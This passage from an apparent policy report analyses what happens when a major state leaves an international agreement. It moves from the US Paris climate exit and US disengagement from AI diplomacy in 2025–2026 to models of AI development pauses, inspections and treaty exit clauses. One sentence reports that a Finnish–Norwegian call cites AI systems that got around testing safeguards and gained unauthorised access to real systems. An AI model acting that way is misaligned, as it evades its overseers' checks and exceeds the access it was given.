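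No other country left the Paris Agreement during the first US exit, and none appears to have followed the second so far. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman 2026) reports that 197 nations sent representatives to the UN climate summit Turkey hosted in November 2026, while the United States sent none. This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest form of contagion, in which other countries leave too, although the second exit is less than a year old. The United States is also due to leave the underlying UN climate convention in 2027, and Kemp thought other countries were more likely to copy that exit.

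Other governments had little reason to follow the United States out of the agreement. Larch and Wanner (2024), in *The consequences of non-participation in the Paris Agreement*, find that most countries would gain very little by staying out while everyone else took part. Majorities also disapproved of the planned American exit in all but three of the 38 countries covered by a 2017 poll that Kenny analysed. The exceptions were Russia, Indonesia and India.

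A country can also stay in and do less, and some have. Gelles and Friedman list several examples:

- The EU softened its plans to phase out petrol cars and weakened some methane rules.
- New Zealand sharply lowered its methane target.
- Canada dropped its consumer carbon charge and a planned cap on emissions from oil and gas production.
- Brazil moved to expand offshore oil drilling.

Britain and Japan went ahead with their plans. Nepal's finance minister told reporters that when the United States withdraws, "other countries also retreat". Several people at the summit shared this view, but the timing alone is not enough to confirm it. Canada's opposition, for instance, was already campaigning against the carbon charge before President Trump returned to office.

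New pledges were weak too. By the end of September 2025, only 64 countries had submitted or announced targets for 2035, according to Tandon and Keating, and no G20 member had strengthened its target for 2030. A year later, Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) estimated that all current pledges would cut emissions to 11% to 15% below 2025 levels by 2035. UNEP's most optimistic path back to 1.5°C requires a 45% cut. Nobody can say how much stronger the pledges would have been if the United States had stayed in the agreement.

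Projected emissions for other countries are more encouraging. UNEP's 2025 report found that lower projected emissions in China and several other countries would outweigh the US increase by 2030. But China's improvement came from renewable power growing faster than demand for electricity, which would probably have happened without the US exit, so it shouldn't count as an indirect gain from the exit.

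Temperature projections show a similar pattern. In both 2025 and 2026, UNEP projected 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, down from 3.1°C in 2024 (UNEP, *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, 2025; ABC News, *UN projections say world is losing ground*, 2026). The projection based on pledges rose to 2.6°C in 2026. ABC News reports an increase of 0.1°C and *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) reports 0.3°C, apparently because they start from different ends of the previous year's range of 2.3 to 2.5°C. UNEP attributes about half of the 0.3°C increase to the loss of the American pledge.

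Actual emissions in 2025 don't show other countries copying the United States either. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes, while every other G20 economy cut its emissions or slowed their growth. The American rise also had causes other than policy, including a cold winter and growing electricity demand from data centres.

The exit's knock-on effects may be greatest in funding, as Urpelainen and Van de Graaf feared. The first exit left the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries, $2 billion short. The second Trump administration has halted this kind of funding. Many poorer countries promise deeper emissions cuts only if they receive foreign help. Tandon and Keating report that these conditional pledges amount to about 2 billion tonnes of emissions in 2030, as much as the whole American pledge. The United States would have paid only part of the cost, but some of those cuts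 are now less likely even if every government keeps its word.

Leadership has also been slow to recover. China's environment minister said in June 2026 that the process would not "even slow down" because some countries were absent (AsiaOne, *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says*, 2026). But Gelles and Friedman found that Beijing had not stepped into the American role. Some people at the summit preferred the United States outside, much as Kemp had argued.

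This evidence does not settle whether Sælen and colleagues are right about the long run. In their model, the harmful effect on other countries' emissions takes years to appear, so they would expect to see little of it in 2026. Events have also departed from their scenarios. President Trump's two terms were not consecutive, and the United States rejoined, made a new pledge and abandoned it within months. These reversals may have harmed US credibility more than a single long absence would have.

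### What carries over to AI

Larch and Wanner's way of combining the direct loss and leakage would work for an AI agreement. If d is the share of the total effort that the leaver was going to supply, and l is the share of everyone else's effort that leaks away, then:

Total loss = d + l × (1 − d)

In the American climate exit, the departing state's share of the reduction (d) is 31.8% and the leakage rate for the rest (l) is 9.4%, which gives a total loss of 38.2%. Under a cap on frontier training, d would be much larger for the United States. In an invented example, if the United States supplied 70% of the restraint and 10% of the rest leaked, its exit would cause a loss of 73%. If China supplied 20% and 30% of the rest leaked, its exit would cause a loss of 44%, with more of it from leakage than from China's own share. As in the climate model, less restrained activity is left to leak when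 the largest participant leaves.

Leakage in AI would mean dangerous development moving to the state outside the agreement. Developers could move their training runs there, probably much faster than a steel company can move a factory, since they can rent a data centre abroad. Researchers could follow if frontier work were legal and better paid there. American and Chinese security rules would block much of the movement between those two countries, so developers leaving a cap that covered the United States might prefer a third country with plenty of electricity. Like India in the climate model, that country would directly remove almost no restraint on AI development by leaving, but its exit could still give others a way around the cap.

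Chips are the closest equivalent to fossil fuels. If members could no longer use them for the largest training runs, the leaver might be able to buy more chips at lower prices. Larch and Wanner found that leakage is worst when suppliers keep producing as prices fall, and chipmakers would be reluctant to leave expensive factories idle. But members would still want chips to run existing models, which would keep prices up. Members could also refuse to sell chips to the leaver. Larch and Wanner mention similar proposals to limit the supply of fossil fuels as well as the demand, which would leave less cheap fuel for countries outside an agreement.

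The reciprocity calculation also applies to AI safety cooperation, but the timing would differ. Much of the twenty-year delay in the climate case comes from five-year pledge cycles, whereas a government could relax its AI rules within months. The pressure to race could make reciprocity stronger between the United States and China than among middle powers, which may behave more like the countries that stayed in the Paris Agreement.

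Measuring the loss as a share of total effort works for carbon emissions and shared AI testing, where contributions add up. Preventing loss of control is closer to a weakest-link problem, where protection depends on whoever contributes least, so a 73% loss of restraint could remove far more than 73% of the protection.

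## What followed when the United States stepped back from AI forums

Between February 2025 and November 2026, the United States refused to sign several AI declarations, declined to back a scientific report and sent only working-level officials to a UN meeting. Other governments kept holding summits and writing declarations. These events offer a partial natural test of the four views that doesn't rely on analogies with missiles or carbon emissions.

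This is only a partial test of a major state's exit because the United States had no binding AI treaty to leave, so stepping back ended almost no legal duties. The test also covers less than two years, and serious AI incidents in 2026 gave governments a separate reason to act.

### From Paris to Barbados

The United States and China both signed the closing declaration of the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 governments, including China's, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The declaration listed shared aims, such as open and trustworthy AI, and did not oblige anyone to test a model. Vice President JD Vance told leaders at the summit that countries would win in AI by building and not by "hand-wringing about safety", according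 to the German Marshall Fund. A month later, the US standards agency dropped "AI safety" from the skills it expected of its partner scientists.

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, none of which deals mainly with AI. The full list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), has 35 bodies outside the UN and 31 inside it. It does not include the OECD, the UN's telecommunication agency or the UN's scientific panel on AI.

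Of the bodies the United States announced it would leave, the closest to AI policy is probably the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of more than 40 governments that defends human rights on the internet. Linzer and Bhatia (2026) explain in *The U.S. Heel Turn on International Cooperation* that the United States helped build the coalition and chaired it in 2023. The coalition had recently produced a detailed blueprint for AI regulation. Linzer and Bhatia also note that the announcement might remain symbolic until officials took the formal steps to leave each body. The direct loss to AI safety was therefore probably very small.

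In February 2026 the United States declined to back the International AI Safety Report and refused to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain. China also refused to sign the declaration, and only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).

The UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states had a seat, and 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The American speaker, a senior adviser from the White House science office, talked about adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues note that the General Assembly had committed in 2024 to holding such a dialogue, so it was not a response to American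 policy.

On 21 September the prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). France, Britain and Japan were not among the first signatories.

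All three joined the Paris Call, which President Macron launched at a meeting on 9 November. Counts of its signatories differ. The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments and nine companies, while Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six and ten. Two weeks after the launch, Macron put the figures at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign.

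Finally, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados.

| Date | Forum or text | Who joined | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Paris summit declaration | About 60 governments | Refused | Signed |
| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report | About 30 countries and organisations | Declined to back it | Backed it |
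| February 2026 | A Coruña declaration on military AI | 35 of 85 countries present | Refused | Refused |
| July 2026 | UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Sent working-level officials | Took part |
| September 2026 | Finnish–Norwegian call | 21 countries and the European Commission by the second day | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | Attended but did not sign | Did not sign |

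### What the United States kept and started

The United States stayed in the network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Signatories of the Paris Call want to use the same network to make test methods and results easier to compare, so the American institute can contribute to technical work that supports a declaration its government did not sign.

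The administration also built a coalition of its own. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on securing the supply of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths. According to Tanner and colleagues, ten new partners joined at a second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of AI growth. The State Department then offered grants of $1 million to $50 million, partly for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports.

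In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which briefly summarizes a Financial Times report.

Other governments kept cooperating with the United States on AI. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the EU joined Pax Silica in June, and their leaders signed the Finnish–Norwegian call three months later. They evidently saw no conflict between working with the United States on supply chains and asking for stricter oversight of the companies based there.

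Pax Silica does little to replace lost safety cooperation because it covers access to technology, not model safety. It might even make a future exit harder to respond to. If the Netherlands withheld chipmaking machines or Taiwan withheld chips, they would now be disrupting a supply arrangement they have endorsed.

### Stronger, weaker or smaller

The September and November 2026 texts address frontier models much more directly than the 2025 summit declaration did. They also differ a lot from each other.

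| Text | Testing | Incident reporting | Risk thresholds | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish–Norwegian call | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | Governments share reports of serious incidents | A possible new institution brings states together when models cross them, but the text sets no values | None |
| Paris Call | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Signatories explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help | None | None |
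| Guterres's appeal | Common methods and independent evaluation | More openness about serious incidents and near misses | "Common baselines", not yet defined | A framework within a year |

The Finnish–Norwegian call has the most demanding text. Its signatories want evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks, and they ask UN members to consider an institution that could set standards and enable verification. But they gave up little by signing, because they are mostly asking for restrictions on companies in other countries. They also promised only to "explore" the institution, and the call's threshold can't trigger a meeting yet because its value hasn't been set.

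The developers had to sign the Paris Call themselves, and its wording on testing is softer. Its promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards is weaker than it sounds, because the standards are those that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For Anthropic and OpenAI, this mainly means the US government, whose own framework for frontier models is voluntary.

Other parts of the Paris Call are more substantial:

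- Developers promise to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, which the American framework mostly misses.
- Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.
- Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and accept that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders.

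The declaration has no penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

The Paris Call is weaker on risk thresholds than commitments companies made before the United States stepped back. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep it below that level. They also promised to publish their plans by February 2025. The Paris Call cites these commitments as groundwork but adds no common limit or new deadline.

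The American absence is not the only possible reason. The French government, which hosted both Paris meetings, had turned from AI risk towards growth before President Trump returned to office. Companies may also have become less willing to accept limits as competition increased.

It isn't clear that American participation would have produced a stronger text either. The United States attended the G7 leaders' meeting at Évian in June 2026. Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' statements did not mention the reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct, even though ministers had updated it only a month earlier. This fits Kemp's argument that a reluctant member can do more harm inside than outside, though no public evidence shows that the American delegation was responsible for the omission.

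Only Guterres has set a date, and he has limited authority to hold anyone to it. The joint call from Bridgetown was for governments to "begin discussions" on a framework. Speaking for himself the same day, Guterres asked them to develop one "within the next year", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, and UN members had not chosen his successor when he spoke. The Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027.

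The UN's breadth also pulls its agenda away from frontier safety. In the UN's consultation before the Geneva session, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The Barbados summit similarly ended with an appeal for investment in the Global South's AI capacity, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Poorer countries have good reasons to want this capacity, but building it does not make frontier models trained elsewhere safer.

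### Whether other governments followed

The military declaration provides the best evidence of contagion. In 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a modest "blueprint for action" at the previous summit in Seoul. In A Coruña, 35 countries signed the declaration. Excluding the United States, the number of supporting countries fell by about 24, or 40%. China's refusal explains none of this fall, because China had not endorsed the 2024 text.

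Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. A US refusal could plausibly spread this way, since a government that depends on American protection may not want to sign something Washington has just rejected. The Dutch defence minister gave another explanation, describing a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while Russia and China move quickly.

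The text had also changed. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and sharing information about national oversight. They had no legal force, but an adviser to the process said some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Some of the 24 would therefore probably have refused even if the United States had signed. Nobody has published a breakdown of their reasons, so the American refusal could account for anywhere from almost none of the fall to most of it.

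Outside military AI, there is little sign that other governments followed the United States. The second Safety Report had about as much government backing as the first. No other member appears to have left the network of testing institutes because of American policy.

Britain's later choices suggest that it was not following the United States when it refused to sign the summit declaration in February 2025, though it looked that way at the time. The British government had objected that the declaration lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. It later signed both the A Coruña declaration and the Paris Call. Three days after signing the Paris Call, it agreed in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to cooperate with Norway on AI security and international governance,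 among other subjects.

Some governments increased their efforts. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). This would be an indirect gain of the kind the third view predicts if the American retreat caused it.

The Finnish–Norwegian call came nineteen months after Vance's speech, and the timing suggests that it mainly had another cause. In the week before the call, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, explained his concern in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He said that the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products. An Anthropic researcher had publicly warned about the pace of development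 the week before. The call mentions AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, but not the United States.

American absence could still have contributed, because leaders would have had less reason to organise something themselves if they had expected Washington to deal with the danger. But attributing the Finnish–Norwegian call entirely to the American exit would count the effect of the incidents as an effect of the exit. Støre would quite possibly have launched a similar call with the United States taking part, and it would then have covered far more of the companies concerned.

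### China's offer

Linzer and Bhatia predicted that authoritarian governments would fill the gap the United States left. China has tried to build its own institutions. In July 2025, five months after the Paris summit, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea later that year at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States skipped. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organisation, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai.

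China had already announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, when the United States was still active in AI diplomacy. Despite the timing, the American retreat was therefore probably not the reason for China's later proposal, though it probably made the offer more attractive.

The new organisation doesn't replace what the United States stopped supporting. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which is closer to the UN's development agenda than to limits on frontier models. A Chinese government research academy came closer to safety work in July by inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. Pooling these could help with routine testing, but its value for frontier safety would depend on whether Chinese developers gave foreign evaluators real access to their best models.

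China signed the 2025 summit declaration and backed the Safety Report, two texts from other governments that do not restrict Chinese developers. It stayed out of the military declaration, the Finnish–Norwegian call and the Paris Call. So China took up some of the diplomatic leadership but did not make the more specific safety promises. It did agree with the United States in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incident alerts. On incident alerts, the two leading states had gone further than the signatories of the Paris Call, who agreed two months later only to explore whether a mechanism would help.

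Countries now have several overlapping groups to choose from, much as the later coalition models predicted. But no group that includes both the United States and China has agreed on testing rules for frontier models, and other governments together account for only about 18% of the AI compute acquired since 2022.

### Companies that signed without their governments

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although the US government did not. Their signatures bring two of the most advanced American developers into a declaration that would otherwise cover very little frontier work, so an agreement without a leading AI state is not always empty.

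The Paris Call still has large gaps in coverage. Google and Meta did not sign it, and the Dutch list includes no Chinese company. Of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, only Microsoft is on the list. Google, Meta, Amazon and the Chinese developer Zhipu had all joined the Seoul commitments in 2024, so the Paris Call covers fewer of the important companies, though it goes into more detail on shutdowns and whistleblowers.

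American companies also had a pledge at home. The Express Tribune reports that a group of technology executives hosted by President Trump in September 2026 agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety. Some may have seen little to gain from a second pledge abroad, especially one their government had declined to sign. This is a guess, and Google and Meta might have stayed out for commercial reasons instead.

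The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, called that month for AI development to slow down. Yet the declaration that the two companies signed in November does not limit how fast or how far a developer may go. Companies were evidently willing to promise disclosure and shutdown mechanisms without their government, but they did not agree to slow down, as one would expect if each feared losing ground to rivals that had not signed.

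Governments could make it harder for companies to stay out of the Paris Call. Macron told the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted to make the power to cut off a foreign model in an emergency "a condition of the sale". Either rule would apply to Google and Meta as much as to the companies that signed, but the Paris Call contains neither.

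## Is there time to repair an exit?

A state that leaves an AI agreement can come back, and about half of the states that leave international organisations do. But they usually take years to return, and AI capabilities change within months, so whether a return repairs the damage depends on what developers build in the meantime.

A state that leaves can take years to return. The United States has left UNESCO and come back twice, after nearly two decades the first time and about five years the second. Both times it returned partly because UNESCO had reformed and partly for reasons of its own. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the Bush administration wanted international support for the Iraq war, and the Biden administration didn't want China to gain influence over global standards while the United States was away. Rivalry with China could also bring the United States back to an AI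 agreement, but at UNESCO it did so only after a change of president.

The third US withdrawal from UNESCO takes effect about 17 months after its announcement (UN News, *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency*, 2025). That gives a cultural organisation comfortable time to adjust, but AI developers release several generations of models in the same period.

### How much changes during an absence

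METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months, faster than the UN panel's range of four to seven months. At the 3.6-month pace, task length would double nearly five times between the announcement of the latest UNESCO exit and the day it takes effect, and about 13 times during a four-year presidential term.

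The trend seems fairly robust as a description of METR's own tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the task lengths were much less certain.

It is less clear that the tests reflect real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with data OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

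A constant 33-fold gap would matter less than it sounds, because it equals about five doublings. Real work would trail the tests by around 18 months and would advance at the same speed. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, a short absence would do less damage than METR's trend implies. Even at one doubling a year, though, the tasks AI can complete would become 32 times longer over a five-year absence.

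### A pause with a shrinking response window

The response window is the time a state has to react before a rival that resumes development gains a decisive advantage. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how this window changes while two rival powers pause frontier development together. The model builds on a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China pause for five years from 2035.

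In Gan's model, one country leads and the other is six months behind. Capability ranges from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, and has to rely increasingly on its own slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. In a simpler version with constant research speed, where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops:

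Catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

With almost no diffusion, the ratio is 1 and a six-month lead lasts six months. When u is 3.9, the ratio is 2 and the same lead lasts 12 months. Gan chose a diffusion rate that reproduces the AI Futures Project's judgements of a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up, rather than measuring diffusion.

During the pause, both countries stop improving their models, so the gap in capability stays the same. But they keep acquiring chips, and their compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times the compute doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts a secret project late in the pause therefore has far more hardware than one that starts early, and catches up with the paused leader in less time.

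Gan then asks whether inspections can deter such a project. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time. If inspectors catch it within the response window, the rival restarts and both end up with 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%.

As the window shrinks, inspectors need to work more intensively to keep that chance at 32%. Neither country will accept an inspection burden above 1.5, because it gains only 1.5 by pausing instead of racing.

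| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. Catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than accept the cost. Gan's planned pause lasts 36 months, so voluntary cooperation stops being worthwhile about halfway through.

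| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worthwhile |

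At month 31.8, only 4.2 months of the pause remain. The follower would need that long to catch up, so the scheduled restart would come before a secret project could succeed. Month 31.8 is not the point at which cheaper monitoring becomes too expensive.

### How far to trust the dates

All these numbers are illustrative. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the monitoring cost is also an assumption. The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates, because the window shrinks in any version where hardware accumulates while capability stays constant.

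The main example may also overstate how much time the United States and China would have. It assumes that the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, but China has acquired about one-seventh as much compute as the United States since 2022. If China's research capacity were also about one-seventh of the United States', Gan's results for more evenly matched rivals suggest that cooperation would stop being worthwhile between month 2.5 and month 8. This comparison is rough because much of that compute is used for things other than research.

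In another respect, the model may be too pessimistic, because it treats a follower's overtaking of the paused leader as decisive. In Gan's simulation, a leader that pauses for the full 36 months and then restarts still reaches the end of the scale first. Overtaking would therefore be decisive only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to gain a military advantage.

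The result also depends on how much danger governments see in a race. Gan's example assumes mild risks. When Gan instead uses the scenario's 80% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the leader's threat to restart believable. With these higher risks, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

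### When the exit is announced

Gan's model concerns secret breakout. A state that leaves openly gives up surprise, so its rival doesn't need inspectors to detect the exit. If the rival can restart within a month or two, even the 5.74-month window at month 24 gives it enough time to stay ahead.

Restarting protects the rival's position but doesn't repair the agreement, because both countries are then racing and each gets 1.0 instead of 2.5. To repair the exit, the other governments would have to bring the state back before its developers, or the rival's, built what the agreement was meant to prevent.

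Hardware that accumulates during a pause also shortens that time. At the start of Gan's pause, a country going at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists. After two years of pausing, it has 16 times as much compute and needs about 6.5 months. Diplomats would have to persuade a country that left to return within that time, whereas the shorter of the United States' two absences from UNESCO lasted about five years.

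A late return to a cap on AI training also restores less, because the country keeps whatever models its developers trained while it was away, and other countries may have copied their methods. By contrast, a country that rejoins UNESCO can resume work on schools and heritage sites much where it left off.

### How much notice a treaty should require

A notice period guarantees the remaining members some time before a lawful exit. Most international organisations require six months to a year, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. They advise the other members to treat an announced exit as a chance to negotiate rather than as final.

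Finke recommends a four-month notice period for leaving a cap on training compute, based on how fast a country can build a data centre. Suppose a state outside the agreement, until then far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the cap before that state can overtake them. The shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but the fastest a developer has completed a frontier facility is about four. A member that gives notice when construction starts would therefore be free to respond by the time the facility opens.

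A four-month notice period is at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010, so most of them require longer notice. The table shows how much AI task lengths would grow during several notice periods at METR's current rate.

| Agreement | Notice period | Growth in AI task length |
|---|---|---|
| New START, Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | 1.8 times |
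| Finke's proposal | 4 months | 2.2 times |
| START | 6 months | 3.2 times |
| Paris Agreement, draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 12 months | 10 times |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 24 months | About 100 times |

Finke aims to protect a member that needs to leave because of an outsider, but doesn't consider how long the remaining members need to prepare for the exit. They would probably want more than four months. Finke also assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in compute. If members could track chips well enough to see the threat earlier, they could accept a longer notice period without falling behind.

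A long notice period can backfire. Finke warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that restricts their sovereignty too much. A government that thinks it can't wait 12 months might start training in secret, and the other members would get no warning.

A notice period also delays the leaving state less if the state spends it preparing. Finke argues that under agreements with a fixed end date, developers who expect no renewal can get ready for a surge. During a notice period, they could likewise build data centres and plan large training runs to start as soon as the limits end. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to remove its large chip clusters during its 12 months' notice, and this risk is a good reason for that rule. If the state obeyed it, the rule would slow the state more than the wait itself.

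### How much the first to leave gains

Agreements also differ in how large a head start they give the first state to break them. In the earlier example from Aarne and Petrie's model, a state gains by defecting only if its chance of winning the race that follows is above 74%. An agreement is therefore more stable if it is designed to keep the head start small.

Aarne and Petrie compare two designs that use tamper-resistant processors attached to AI chips. Under a verification-based agreement, the processors let other countries verify what the chips have been doing but don't block any computations. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips will not run forbidden computations, and the rules change only when all or most members sign an update.

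The ruleset can give a cheat a bigger advantage than verification alone, although it looks safer. If one state secretly finds a way to unlock its chips, its rival's chips stay locked, and the rival may need a long time to unlock them. Under verification alone, the rival can restart as soon as it detects the violation, which keeps the first defector's chance of winning closer to 50%. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification would probably be more stable, unless breaking the rules for a few hours could be decisive, which they don't find very plausible at present.

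If a state leaves openly, a ruleset-based agreement holds up better than a verification-based one. A state leaving a verification-based agreement can immediately use all of its chips for forbidden training, and so can everyone else, so the agreement could collapse into a fast and dangerous race. A state leaving a ruleset-based agreement would have to make new, unrestricted chips, which would give the others time to react, particularly if no single country could manufacture the chips alone. Negotiators would have to decide whether secret cheating or sudden withdrawal worried them more. The United States announced all of its exits from arms treaties, which suggests that sudden withdrawal deserves at least as much attention.

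Repair also gets harder with time in this model. Aarne and Petrie treat joining an agreement as another round of the same game, in which a state that is ahead has less reason to cooperate. Suppose a state had a 60% chance of winning when it left, and an 85% chance after a year of unrestricted development. With the same example values, racing would then be worth 1.15 times as much to it as the original agreement, so the other members would have to offer terms at least 15% better to get it back. If it had cheated before leaving, they would also wonder what else it was hiding. It could offer more transparency for a while, but once they had found one secret data centre, they would suspect there were more.

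### When a short absence does little harm

Most of this section concerns agreements that restrain frontier development. Leaving a weak agreement for a year or two may do almost no damage. If the United States backs the next edition of the Safety Report, its absence from the 2026 edition will probably have done little harm. UNESCO's leadership says it prepared for the latest American exit by diversifying its funding. The United States now provides 8% of the budget, and private contributions have doubled since 2018. A shared AI testing programme could similarly replace American money, but access to American models would be harder to replace.

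A strong agreement can greatly reduce the risk before it fails. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race from the start and 27% if they first pause for 12 months to do safety research. If one country openly left after a year and both restarted, they would be in roughly that second position and would keep most of the benefit. But this assumes that the first country to reach the end of the scale also ends the danger from the other. If each country remains dangerous until it gets there itself, even a 24-month pause leaves a 79% risk, compared with 99% for an immediate race.

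Allowing exit can also help an agreement come into existence. Finke cites Koremenos and Nau on exit clauses as an incentive to join, and expects the incentive to matter for AI because governments may change their minds about its risks faster than in other fields. For example, suppose the United States and China have a 30% chance of joining a treaty that neither can leave, and a 50% chance of joining one with an easy exit. If one of them later leaves in 30% of the cases where they join, both remain members in 35% of all cases, compared with 30% under the stricter treaty. The easy exit does worse on this measure once the chance of using it passes 40%. That threshold would be higher if the years before an exit have some value, as they do in Gan's scenario, and lower if a sudden restart with accumulated chips is more dangerous than never having paused.

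## A worked estimate of the total effect

The direct loss, other states' responses and the length of the absence combine into one estimate with simple arithmetic. For AI, most of the numbers that go into it are guesses, but two people who disagree about an exit can at least find out which guess they disagree about. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the agreement, the state that leaves and the counterfactual, which should normally be the same government staying in reluctantly.
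2. Estimate how much the agreement adds to each member's safety effort, on a scale from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution that experts know of).
3. Multiply each state's figure by its share of frontier capability. The sum is what the agreement adds overall.
4. Take the leaving state's part of that sum as the direct loss.
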